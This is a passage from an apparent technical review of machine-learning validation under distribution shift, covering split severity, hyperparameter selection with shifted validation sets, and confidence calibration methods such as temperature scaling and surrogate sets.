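Chemists can measure the distance between two molecules by describing each one by its substructures and comparing the descriptions. Tossou and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Molecular Out-Of-Distribution*, characterise a deployment by the distances from its molecules to the training set. They report that the shifts in real use can reduce predictive performance by up to 60 per cent and uncertainty calibration quality by up to 40 per cent.

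In the protocol from Tossou and colleagues, the chemist chooses the existing splitting method whose test-to-training distances most closely match the deployment-to-training distances. Someone who screens close relatives of known drugs would therefore get a milder split than someone who screens an unfamiliar library, even if both train on the same data. Using this protocol, Tossou and colleagues found that the choice of molecular representation and the use of algorithms with built-in uncertainty estimates were crucial to performance under shift.

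A single split gives only one performance estimate, which is a problem if the deployment molecules are not yet known. *A new framework for evaluating model out-of-distribution generalisation for the biochemical domain* instead proposes a metric of expected performance as test molecules become less similar to the training set.

### Too mild or too severe?

Some molecular splits are much more severe than others. Krzakala, Melo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MSAlign* for the task of identifying a molecule from its mass spectrum. They encoded each spectrum and molecule as a list of numbers and computed a Wasserstein distance between the training and test sets, averaged over many one-dimensional projections. They then divided this distance by its value for a random split, so a severity of 1 means no shift.

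| Training and test molecules must differ in | Severity, simple encoding | Severity, learned encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Structure | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Chemical formula | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Scaffold | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Structure, by at least ten edits | 9.1 | 15.9 |

Krzakala and colleagues recommend the formula split because they expect molecules in practice to share some similarity with known ones. This expectation is a judgement about deployment that the table doesn't test, because it compares each split only with a random one. How severe a split looks also depends on the encoding. The ten-edit split looks about as severe as the scaffold split under one encoding and nearly twice as severe under the other.

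The severity of a split can change which model performs best. Two existing methods, MIST and MVP, both receive the correct chemical formula as a hint. On the formula split, MIST ranked the right molecule first for 41 per cent of spectra and MVP for 23 per cent. On the ten-edit split, MIST did so for 16 per cent and MVP for 26 per cent. A practitioner who validated on one of these splits would have chosen the worse method for deployment data that resembled the other.

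A classifier offers another way to measure severity. Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *FLUXtrapolation*, use one in a benchmark built on hourly data from 207 towers that measure the exchange of carbon and water between ecosystems and the air. Scientists want these figures for places without towers, so the benchmark has three scenarios:

- **Temporal:** train on 2015 to 2018 and test on 2019 to 2022 at the same towers.
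- **Spatial:** test on 40 randomly chosen towers.
- **Temperature:** test on the 40 towers with the warmest climates.

Fries and colleagues trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each set) is about 50 per cent if the two sets are indistinguishable and 100 per cent if they are completely separate. Balanced accuracy was lowest in the temporal scenario, higher in the spatial scenario and highest in the temperature scenario.

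A practitioner can check a validation split by running the same classifier twice, once to separate training inputs from deployment inputs and once to separate training inputs from validation inputs. If its accuracy is 90 per cent for deployment and 60 per cent for validation, the split is too mild. If those figures are reversed, the split is too severe.

Accuracy stops being informative once the sets no longer overlap. On the line, a single threshold separates 0 to 9 from the deployment points perfectly, and would still do so if they lay at 1,000, whereas a distance between the sets would keep growing. If the classifier is trained and scored on different hours from the same towers, it may also learn to recognise individual towers rather than a general difference in climate.

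Of the benchmark's default validation sets for the spatial, temporal and temperature scenarios, only the spatial one closely matches its test. In that scenario, Fries and colleagues hold out 20 random training towers and test on 40 random towers. In the temporal scenario they hold out 2018, so validation covers predictions one year ahead, while the test covers up to four. With four years of training data, the longest possible validation gap is three years. In the temperature scenario they hold out 20 random towers, although the test towers are all warmer than the training ones. Holding out the 20 warmest training towers would match the test more closely. Fries and colleagues offer these sets as a reproducible baseline, allow users to choose others, and leave open whether a better validation set would improve the results.

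Measures based on inputs also miss any change in the relation of output to input. Fries and colleagues estimated this separately by reweighting the test data to resemble the training inputs and seeing how much the error still rose:

| Output | Temporal | Spatial | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water loss from plants and soil | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Carbon uptake by photosynthesis | 14% | 17% | 2% |
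| Net carbon exchange | 9% | 9% | 3% |

For both carbon outputs, the scenario with the largest shift in inputs had the smallest conditional shift. That result is fragile, because a different weighting raised the two low figures to 8 and 7 per cent. The method also has to exclude the test points furthest from the training data, because there is nothing to compare them with. It needs test labels, so a practitioner can apply it to past shifts but not to a deployment that has not begun.

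### What matching costs

A split has to remove training data to create distance, and this can inflate the validation error. Suppose the outputs follow a straight line with a noise variance of 1, and the practitioner fits a line by least squares. A line fitted to all ten points has an expected squared error of about 2.2 at 14, which is 5 units beyond the data. A line fitted only to the points from 0 to 4 has an expected squared error of 6.1 at 9, also 5 units out. Validation therefore overstates the error almost threefold at the same distance, because five points close together give a poor estimate of the slope. The validation estimate is even higher than the full fit's expected error at 20, which is about 4.0.

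The smaller sample can also change which settings look best. Suppose the practitioner is choosing between the straight line and a constant, and the true slope is 0.2. With training points from 0 to 4, the constant has an expected error of 3.2 at 9 and beats the line's 6.1. With all ten points, the line's 2.2 at 14 easily beats the constant's 4.7. The matched split therefore favours the wrong model, whereas plain leave-one-out validation would on average favour the right one. Retraining the chosen model on all the data would not undo the choice. (This depends on the straight line being correct. If the true curve bent after 9, neither split would reveal it.)

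Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulations. For strongly clustered points, two folds matched the distance to deployment best but overstated the error, since each model trained on only about half the data. Four or six folds matched the distance less well but estimated the error better. They recommend four or five folds for such points.

Holding out whole units also leaves fewer independent tests. Baygin and colleagues warn that estimates from leaving out one medical centre at a time are very uncertain when there are only a few centres.

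Even a validation split that perfectly matches the distance to deployment may not match its difficulty. Fries and colleagues caution that distances between observed inputs may not reflect the inputs that matter most for prediction. Geographical matching also ignores direction. On the line, holding out 0 and training on 5 to 9 gives a distance of 5 but tests extrapolation to the left. Difficulty can also vary under a single rule, as Antoniuk and colleagues found when they held out rare values for ten molecular properties. Some models predicted density and heat capacity almost as well for the held-out molecules as for ordinary ones, but no model did well on the properties that depend on electronic structure, such as the energies of the outermost electrons.

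The distance to deployment also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model is trained on concrete specimens up to 28 days old and deployed on concrete aged 90 days. Ratios of ages are probably a better guide than differences here, because hardening slows with age. Ninety days is 3.2 times 28 days, and an engineer can roughly match that ratio by training on specimens up to a week old and validating on 28-day ones, a ratio of four. No split of the training set can reproduce the 62-day difference. For deployment at one year, which is 13 times 28 days, matching the ratio would leave only specimens about two days old or younger to train on.

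## Do shifted validation splits choose better hyperparameters?

A validation split that is as far from the training data as the deployment data are can give a better estimate of deployment error and still lead researchers to select the wrong model. To test whether shifted splits lead to better choices than random ones, researchers have to use each type of split to select from the same kinds of candidates, then compare the selected models on labelled deployment data.

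### Leaving out a domain

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports an early large comparison. Its testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain as the target, trained on the others, and repeated this for every domain. For each of nine training algorithms, they drew 20 random hyperparameter configurations and chose among them in three ways.

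Pooled (in-distribution) validation holds out a random fifth of every training domain and picks the configuration with the highest accuracy on the combined held-out examples. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all but one of the training domains, scores the model on the one left out, repeats this for every domain, and averages the scores. It then retrains the model on all the training domains with the chosen configuration. The "oracle" picks the configuration with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the target domain. A practitioner could not do this, but it gives a rough idea of how much a better choice could improve accuracy.

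Pooled validation assumes that the target resembles the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that all the domains, including the target, are draws from one wider population of domains. These are the target accuracies for ordinary training, in per cent:

| Dataset | Pooled | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
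| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Leave-one-domain-out validation had the lower average accuracy for all nine algorithms, by 2.1 to 5.2 points. For ordinary training, most of the 3.2-point difference comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which a digit's colour predicts its label differently in each domain. The dataset has only three domains, so with one hidden for testing and another left out for validation, each model trains on a single domain and cannot learn that colour is unreliable. Without Colored MNIST, the average difference is 0.8 points.

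The oracle column is not a strict upper bound. On Office-Home, the oracle did slightly worse than pooled validation, probably because of noise and because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not use it for early stopping.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *WILDS* (2020), using datasets closer to real deployments, such as photographs from wildlife cameras. Most of their datasets have both a shifted validation set and an in-distribution one, for example new photographs from the training cameras. For their baseline models, choosing on the shifted set gave comparable or higher accuracy on shifted test data. They suggest that the results may disagree because their datasets tend to have many domains, while DomainBed's have a few that can differ as much as cartoons and photographs. They also note differences in procedure.

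Later results also favour shifted validation data, though only slightly. In *Wild-Tab* (2023), a benchmark for regression on tables, validation on shifted domains gave marginally better results for ordinary training on weather data. When all the data come from one domain, no domain can be held out for validation, so *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) distorts the validation images artificially. Selecting models on the distorted set gave better results than selecting them on the standard one, and the gain was larger for a hyperparameter meant to improve generalisation across domains.

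### Making the two sets as different as possible

Napoli and White (2024), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, go further and look for the split that makes training and validation data differ most. They start from distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. Here that would mean finding, for each model, the split on which it has the highest validation error, and then picking the model for which this error is lowest. Solving that directly takes a lot of computation, so they use a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

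validation error ≤ training error + MMD + a term for how well one model could fit both sets.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two samples are. A kernel maps every example to a point in a new space, and the MMD is the distance between the average training point and the average validation point. With a linear kernel, this is the distance between the two sets' mean features. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD also reflects differences in spread and shape.

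Finding the split with the largest MMD turns out to be a clustering problem. For n examples, of which n_T go to training and n_V to validation,

MMD² = n / (n_T n_V) × (total scatter − scatter within the two sets),

where scatter is the sum of squared distances from a mean. The total is fixed, so with fixed set sizes the largest MMD comes from the two tightest clusters. Take the four values 0, 1, 10 and 11, whose total scatter is 101. Splitting them into {0, 1} and {10, 11} leaves a scatter of 1 within the sets, so MMD² is 100 and the means are 10 apart. Splitting them into {0, 10} and {1, 11} leaves 100, and the means are only 1 apart.

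The algorithm is a constrained version of k-means clustering:

1. Fine-tune a network on all the labelled data and record its internal features for each example.
2. Assign the examples to two provisional clusters.
3. Compute the distance from each example to the centre of each cluster. For large datasets, approximate this using a random subset.
4. Reassign all the examples at once so that the total distance is as small as possible, while a fixed share of each class (one-fifth in the experiments) goes to validation. Do this with either cluster as the validation set, and keep the better result.
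5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the clusters stop changing.

Without the constraint in step 4, the clusters might follow the classes, and validation would test the model on classes it had never seen. The constraint can also fix the share of each class within each domain. Step 4 is a linear program, which a standard solver can solve exactly.

Napoli and White tested the method on six datasets, with ten random configurations per search. For the last three datasets in the table, the training algorithm also used unlabelled target inputs. The entries are target accuracies in per cent.

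| Dataset | Random split | Leave-one-domain-out | Clusters, linear kernel | Clusters, Gaussian kernel | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | 84.0 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| Humpbacks (whale calls) | 76.4 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 85.4 |
| SVIRO (car seats) | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| VLCS (objects) | 70.7 | 71.3 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| PACS (objects) | 80.3 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.4 |
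| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 38.7 | 37.3 | 43.0 | 40.1 | 45.8 |
| Average | 74.7 | 75.6 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 80.1 |

Cluster splits beat the random split on every dataset, by two to three points on average. After rescaling so that each dataset counts equally, they closed about half of the gap between the random split and the oracle. The largest gain was on VLCS, where the random split's accuracy has a standard error of 2.9 points. Napoli and White chose combinations of dataset and algorithm in which the oracle did much better than a random split, because no selection method could show a benefit otherwise. The averages therefore overstate the gain to expect on an arbitrary dataset.

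A different split also changes the training data, which could itself affect accuracy. To check this, Napoli and White trained models on each split's training set but used the oracle to choose among them. Average accuracy was 80.1 per cent for random splits and 80.4 and 80.2 for cluster splits, so the gains came from better selection. For leave-one-domain-out splits, it fell to 76.9 per cent because those models were not trained on the left-out domain.

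Leave-one-domain-out selection also looks better under that control than in the main results. Its choices averaged 1.3 points below the oracle's choices from the same training sets, compared with about 3 points for the cluster splits and 5.4 for random splits. It seems to have selected well from models that had too little training data, though the comparison is rough, since its choice on PACS beat the oracle's. Napoli and White suggest that lost training data may also explain the poor results in DomainBed. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz retrained the chosen configuration on all the training domains, so the missing data could only have affected which configuration they chose.

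### A large difference in the wrong direction

The bound that motivates cluster splits limits how high a model's validation error can be, and a larger MMD raises that limit. The bound does not involve the target, so it does not imply that the models with the lowest error on a distant validation set will also have the lowest error on a target that is distant in some other way.

The earlier ridge example with two features shows that a shifted validation set can lead to a worse choice than plain source validation. The best penalty was 3 for the source, 10 for target A and 1 for target B, although both targets lay further out. A practitioner who validated on data resembling B and then deployed on A would choose a penalty of 1 and have an excess risk of 0.262, compared with 0.078 under plain source validation. Clustering would probably lead to this mistake, because it splits along the feature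 that varies most in the source, and target A differs from the source only in the other feature.

Napoli and White measured the MMD on a subset of the whale recordings, with no class constraint. It was 0.22 between training and validation, 0.15 between training and target, and 0.15 between validation and target. The validation set was further from the training set than the target was, as intended, but it was no closer to the target than the training set was. On the full whale dataset, cluster splits gained less than two of a possible nine points.

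As evidence, Napoli and White report the correlation between a split's MMD and the target accuracy of the model selected with it. The correlation was positive on five of the six datasets and negative on PACS, but each was calculated from just five types of split, and only the one for Camelyon17 was statistically significant. Even on Camelyon17, a cluster split that also balanced the hospitals had 13 times the MMD of the leave-one-domain-out split but led to the same accuracy, 85.6 per cent.

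There are still reasons to expect some benefit. The features come from a network trained for the task, so the clusters differ in ways that affect its predictions. If some configurations perform poorly under many kinds of shift, almost any hard validation set will expose them. A practitioner who knows what will change in deployment can also cluster on that property, such as stain colour in tissue slides or background in wildlife photographs.

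### Three known domains and an unknown fourth

The most careful test so far of choosing hyperparameters on shifted validation splits had a largely negative result. Zaveri (2026) reported two studies in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*.

Zaveri compared pooled validation with a domain-aware score on two datasets. The domains in PACS are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Those in the other dataset are reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products, which a model has to classify as positive or negative. Each domain served in turn as the target, leaving three source domains. The domain-aware score is half the mean of the three leave-one-domain-out accuracies plus half the lowest of them, so a configuration that fails badly on one domain scores lower than it would under a plain average.

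Each search tried 100 configurations, chosen either at random or by particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards the best scores found so far. Zaveri repeated every search ten times. The results are percentages of balanced accuracy on the target, which is the average of the accuracies on each class.

| Search and score | PACS | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm, pooled | 73.52 | 83.07 |
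| Swarm, domain-aware | 73.40 | 82.73 |
| Random, pooled | 73.05 | 82.87 |
| Random, domain-aware | 72.54 | 82.48 |

With the swarm, the domain-aware score lowered accuracy on PACS by 0.12 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −1.03 to +0.83, so the score could have hurt or helped there. On the reviews, it lowered accuracy by 0.34 points (interval −0.65 to −0.05) and did worse in nine of the ten repetitions. That loss is small but probably real, and most of it came from electronics, where accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

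The swarm found configurations with higher domain-aware scores than random search did, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the result. On the reviews, these configurations still did worse in deployment than those random search chose with pooled validation. The domain-aware score also required three training runs per configuration instead of one. Zaveri then reduced the weight on the worst domain to a quarter, which gained 0.31 points on PACS, well within the noise, and lost 0.41 on the reviews.

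### One rule, frozen before the test

For the second study, Zaveri designed a new rule using VLCS and Office-Home, which have four domains each. All the selection rules chose from the same 64 configurations, and Zaveri measured the target accuracy of every one. After seeing those results, Zaveri settled on a rule with two steps. It keeps the 16 configurations with the best pooled validation scores, then picks the one with the highest value of

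mean leave-one-domain-out accuracy − standard deviation across domains.

A configuration with accuracies of 71, 72 and 73 on three left-out domains scores 71.2. One with 70, 72 and 80 has a higher mean but scores 69.7.

Zaveri fixed this rule before training or testing on two more datasets. Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and SVIRO has images of the rear seats of ten car models, which together give 14 new target domains. On each target, Zaveri compared the rule's choice with pooled validation's choice, averaging over five training runs.

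| | Mean difference (points) | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | +0.097 | 5 | 9 |

The 95 per cent interval for the combined difference runs from −0.685 to +0.960. Zaveri gave the two datasets equal weight, as planned. Giving the 14 targets equal weight would change the estimate to −0.05. Differences on individual targets were much larger, from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 on one car model. The rule's choice had a better leave-one-domain-out score than the pooled choice in all 14 cases, but it did better on the target in only five.

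The results make an average gain of more than about one point unlikely on these two datasets. They don't rule out a gain or loss of half a point, so they don't show that the two rules are equivalent. The interval reflects variation among the targets within the two datasets, and we can infer little from it about a third. The experiment tested only a mild adjustment, because the shortlist kept the rule close to pooled validation. Zaveri did not test cluster splits. All the image models shared one pretrained network, most of it frozen, and trained for only 200 steps.

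The complete measurements on VLCS and Office-Home suggest why there was little to gain. The rank correlation between pooled validation scores and target accuracies was 0.81 on VLCS and 0.94 on Office-Home, and the average regret was 0.9 points. For plain leave-one-domain-out accuracy, the correlation was slightly higher on Office-Home (0.98) but lower on VLCS (0.67), and the average regret was 2.1 points. A better rule would have had more room to improve selection on the protein tasks described earlier, where rank transfer was close to zero, but none of these studies includes a task like that.

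### Harder validation items from the test distribution

Another way to shift a validation set is to add harder examples. Duneau (July 2025) tried this in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, using models that read short stories about people moving between rooms and answer questions such as whether Bill is in the kitchen. The main test was whether models trained on shorter stories could handle longer ones built from the same words and rules.

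Half of Duneau's preferred validation set consisted of the harder examples from the training distribution, and the other half of manageable examples from the test distribution. The second half therefore contained labelled examples of the shift that the test measured, though not the test items. This makes the method a partial oracle, so its results are not evidence about validation splits built only from the training distribution.

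The selection score rewards accuracy on the familiar half, a, and penalises any drop to accuracy b on the unfamiliar half:

score = a × [1 − 2 × max(0, a − b)].

A model with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.70 scores 0.54, while one with 0.75 and 0.70 scores 0.68. Even with help from the test distribution, the score led to good models in only three of five ways of dividing the data, and these were not always the best available. Duneau found the estimates volatile, probably because the validation sets were small. A high score also sometimes came with lower test accuracy, since the formula can rank a consistent model above a more accurate one. Duneau still recommends the method, because ordinary validation left too many candidates with nearly the same score.

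### Why the results differ

Much of Zaveri's disagreement with Napoli and White may come from a difference in how much room there was for improvement. In Napoli and White's experiments, the random split fell an average of 5.4 points short of the oracle, and cluster splits recovered about half of that. Recovering half of the 0.9-point regret that Zaveri measured on VLCS and Office-Home would gain less than half a point, which is well inside the interval from the frozen test.

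Whether a shifted validation split helps also depends on the type of shift. Holding out one camera is a reasonable way to choose hyperparameters for a new camera if cameras differ in similar ways. Performance on cartoons and paintings, however, may be little help in choosing hyperparameters for sketches.

More source domains should help, partly because leaving one out removes less of the training data. Each trial model loses one-third of its domains when there are three, and one-ninth when there are nine. But the frozen rule did worse on SVIRO, which had nine source domains per target, than on Terra Incognita, which had three, so the number of domains can't be the whole explanation.

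Scores from a few domains are also noisy. Across Zaveri's 14 targets, the difference between the two chosen configurations had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If differences between other configurations vary as much, an average over three left-out domains has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point advantage would require roughly 80 domains. Penalties for the worst domain or for variation between domains can add to the noise. Retraining adds more noise, as the standard deviation of the same configuration's accuracy across training runs was typically 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 on SVIRO.

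This noise tends to inflate the winner's score more when there are more candidates. If all the candidates were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score would be too high by about 1.5 points on average with 10 candidates and 2.3 with 64. Napoli and White used 10 per search, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz 20, and Zaveri 64 or 100. A larger pool may also contain better configurations, so deployment accuracy could rise or fall overall.

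Finally, a selection rule can overfit the datasets used to design it. After the frozen test, Zaveri compared nine domain-aware rules, including the frozen one, on all four image datasets. Their average effects ranged from −0.47 to +0.09 points relative to pooled validation. Zaveri then repeatedly picked whichever option did best on three of the datasets, either one of the rules or pooled validation, and applied it to the fourth. This lost 0.43 points on average, mostly because of a 1.9-point loss on VLCS. A practitioner who chooses the selection rule that did best on past deployments runs the same risk, because each deployment counts as only one example.

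## Can simulated shifts correct overconfident uncertainty?

Shifted validation data did little to improve the choice among dozens of configurations in Zaveri's experiments. Correcting a model's confidence with such data may be easier, because it can require estimating only a single number.

### One temperature for every input

With temperature scaling, a classifier with raw scores z₁, z₂, … and temperature T gives class k the probability

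pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The practitioner picks the temperature T that gives the validation labels the highest average log probability. The temperature does not change which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

Suppose a two-class network's scores always differ by 4. Without scaling, its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98 per cent. If it is right on 90 per cent of the validation examples, the best temperature is 1.82, which lowers its confidence to 90 per cent. If it is right on only 70 per cent of deployment examples, the temperature should be 4.72, but we cannot learn this from the validation labels. In real networks the scores usually move closer together on harder inputs, which lowers confidence somewhat, but accuracy tends to fall further.

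Shift can also make a calibrated classifier underconfident. In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) calibrated a deliberately imperfect classifier on simulated source data. Among points with a stated probability between 70 and 80 per cent, 70 to 80 per cent were positive in the source, but nearly all were positive in the target. A classifier that had learned the true relation between inputs and labels would have been calibrated on both.

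Temperature scaling gives an underconfident model a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence and can worsen calibration under shift. Suppose a model chooses between two classes whose scores differ by 2, so its confidence is 88 per cent. If it is right on 95 per cent of validation examples, the best temperature is 0.68, which raises its confidence to 95 per cent. If its accuracy in deployment is only 85 per cent, the correction has increased the calibration error from 3 points to 10. Temperature scaling had this effect on the EVA image model under heavy distortion, and Hekler and colleagues found that three more flexible methods did too.

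*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82 on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The effect on calibration error was mixed, but confidence in wrong predictions rose in every case, necessarily so because a temperature below 1 raises confidence in every prediction. The rise still matters clinically because an average calibration error can hide it.

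### Altered copies of the validation images

If familiar images give too low a temperature, a practitioner can make the validation images harder and keep their labels. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, did this with pixelation:

1. Make five copies of the validation set, each more heavily pixelated than the last, and keep the original as a sixth set.
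2. Fit a separate temperature on each set.
3. Compute the model's average confidence on unlabelled target images.
4. Find the set on which the model's average confidence is closest to that value, and use its temperature.

The altered copies are called surrogate sets. About 100 target images were enough for step 3. A simpler version fits one temperature on all six sets together and needs no target images.

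The table compares the calibration errors of both versions with those of ordinary temperature scaling and TransCal, which weights the validation data by an estimated density ratio. ImageNet-V2 is a set of newly collected photographs, Office-Home has 12 shifts between image styles, and VisDA shifts from computer-rendered objects to real photographs. The VisDA row averages results for six adaptation algorithms.

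| Target | Uncorrected | Ordinary temperature | TransCal | Matched set | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.123 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| ImageNet sketches | 0.223 | 0.161 | 0.522 | 0.107 | 0.159 |
| Office-Home | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.113 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| VisDA | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.272 | 0.172 | 0.141 |

Matching helped most on the sketches, which look nothing like pixelated photographs. The method assumes that two sets with the same average confidence need the same correction, regardless of why they are hard.

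That assumption failed on Office-Home. In four of the 12 shifts, the matched version had the same error as ordinary temperature scaling to the last reported digit, so it presumably selected the unaltered set. In one of these, the shift from art to clip art, the error was 0.281. The network must have been about as confident on the clip art as on familiar art, though it was right far less often, so average confidence would not have revealed the shift. These networks had already trained on unlabelled target images, which may have made them confident on those images.

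### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have not retested surrogate sets directly, but they are relevant. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new scanners, tissue stains and camera locations. They point out that a calibrator fitted on altered images can correct only for shifts that the alterations capture.

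Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective step for single models was to add a few images unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures, to the validation set. One calibrator designed for shift requires such images, so they gave them to the ordinary calibrators as well to make the comparison fair. Recent methods aimed at shift did not necessarily do significantly better than simpler ones. For ensembles, the texture images worsened the balance between calibration on familiar data and on shifted data, and the best approach was to calibrate each member before combining them. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models gave the best calibration overall.

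*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) replaces the single temperature with an adaptive one. On distorted CIFAR-100 images, the method had a lower average error at every severity than the other methods tested, including one that used extra images from outside the task. Its error still grew steadily as the distortion increased.

### Target inputs without labels

Several methods use unlabelled target inputs more directly. Pampari and Ermon multiply each validation loss by the density ratio before fitting the temperature. Their method has the same requirements as weighted validation. TransCal's error of 0.522 on the sketches illustrates how large the error can be when the weights are bad.

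Chan, Alaa and colleagues (2020), in *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift*, change the training instead. They start from Monte Carlo dropout, which measures uncertainty by the spread of predictions made with random units switched off. In their version, transductive dropout, a second network sets the dropout rate for each input. Training rewards accurate predictions on the source. It also treats V/(1 + V), where V is the predictive variance, as the probability that an input came from the target, which rewards high variance on target inputs and low variance on source inputs.

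Their one-dimensional example has 50 source inputs with mean 7 and 50 target inputs with mean 11, both normal with variance 4. The outputs follow a rising curve with gentle waves. Density-ratio weighting would reduce the effective sample size of the source data from 50 to about one. Ordinary dropout gave intervals that stayed too narrow as the inputs moved away from the source, while transductive dropout widened them where source points were sparse.

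They also trained models on 240,486 American prostate cancer patients to predict mortality among 10,086 British ones. The middle column below gives the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher stated uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one.

| Method | Ranking of errors | Mean width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.730 | 0.093 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.782 | 0.037 |
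| Input-dependent dropout, no target inputs | 0.808 | 0.197 |
| Transductive dropout | 0.857 | 0.130 |

More than half of the gain over ordinary dropout came from letting the rate vary by input, before any target data were used. Chan and colleagues did not measure coverage, so the intervals could rank errors well and still be too narrow, as the ensembles' intervals were in the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues. Chan and colleagues describe tuning under covariate shift as an open problem, and for validation they used American patients selected to resemble the British ones.

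The unlabelled inputs show where the target lies but not how wrong the model is there. If source and target were identical and equally large, the extra training term alone would favour V/(1 + V) = one-half, and therefore V = 1, everywhere. By comparison, the noise variance in the one-dimensional example is 0.01. The rest of the training objective counteracts this effect, but the balance depends on a weight that someone has to choose.

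### Matching accuracy at each level of confidence

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, May 2026) shows that a classifier stays calibrated under covariate shift if and only if, at every confidence level, the source and target inputs assigned that confidence have the same average probability of being classified correctly, even if the inputs themselves differ greatly.

Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident about two kinds of image, but is right on 90 per cent of one kind and 70 per cent of the other. If the source data have equal numbers of each, the model is calibrated there. If three-quarters of the target images are of the harder kind, it is right on only 75 per cent of them. A shift that kept the mix equal would not harm calibration.

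They turn this condition into a training loss. For confidence bin j, let aⱼ and bⱼ be the average estimated chances of a correct prediction among source and target inputs, and let wⱼ be the share of target inputs in that bin. The loss is

Σⱼ wⱼ |aⱼ − bⱼ|,

and training minimises it together with the usual classification loss. Since the target has no labels, an extra output layer estimates the chance that each prediction is correct.

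The next table gives a selection of the calibration errors. PseudoCal is an earlier method that blends images to imitate target data.

| Target and network | Uncorrected | Ordinary temperature | PseudoCal | New loss | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (PACS), ResNet50 | 0.223 | 0.209 | 0.073 | 0.069 | 0.038 |
| House numbers (SVHN), LeNet-5 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.524 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
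| ImageNet sketches, ViT-L | 0.558 | 0.537 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.015 |

These are large improvements, and accuracy changed by about two points at most. But confidence on the house numbers was still off by more than 20 points on average. (For the sketches, Dong and colleagues give 1.47 per cent both as the error on the source and as the error on the target after calibration with target labels. Two other datasets show the same duplication, so one of the labels may be mistaken.)

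The weak point is the extra output layer, which learns from source labels whether predictions are correct. If this layer is overconfident on unfamiliar images, the loss can be low while the classifier remains badly calibrated. Under the covariate shift assumption, the true relation between images and labels is the same in the source and target, but a network trained on the source may not have learned that relation where the source has no examples.

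Unlabelled inputs can also set the size of conformal prediction sets, which list the classes a classifier can't rule out. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) converts source examples into imitation target examples and compares the model's confidence on these and on real target inputs. It then subtracts the estimated mismatch from the permitted share of misses. With a permitted share of 10 per cent and a mismatch of 4 percentage points, it builds sets for 94 per cent coverage. If the mismatch is 10 points or more, the permitted share becomes zero. This safeguard is sensible but, like surrogate sets, it depends on the mismatch showing up in the model's confidence.

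### Small samples as simulated shifts

Slavutsky and Blei (2025) propose a method that needs nothing from the target in advance. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the posterior over a model's parameters θ stays the same whichever new input x* arrives. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* instead uses a prior that depends on x*. It is proportional to exp(E), where

E = Σᵢ ∫ log p(y | xᵢ, θ) dy + ∫ log p(y | x*, θ) dy,

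and the sum runs over the training inputs. For two classes, each integral becomes log[p(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability of one class. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the prior favours parameters that leave the prediction at x* uncertain. Parameters that predict 0.95 there get about a fifth of the weight of parameters that predict 0.5.

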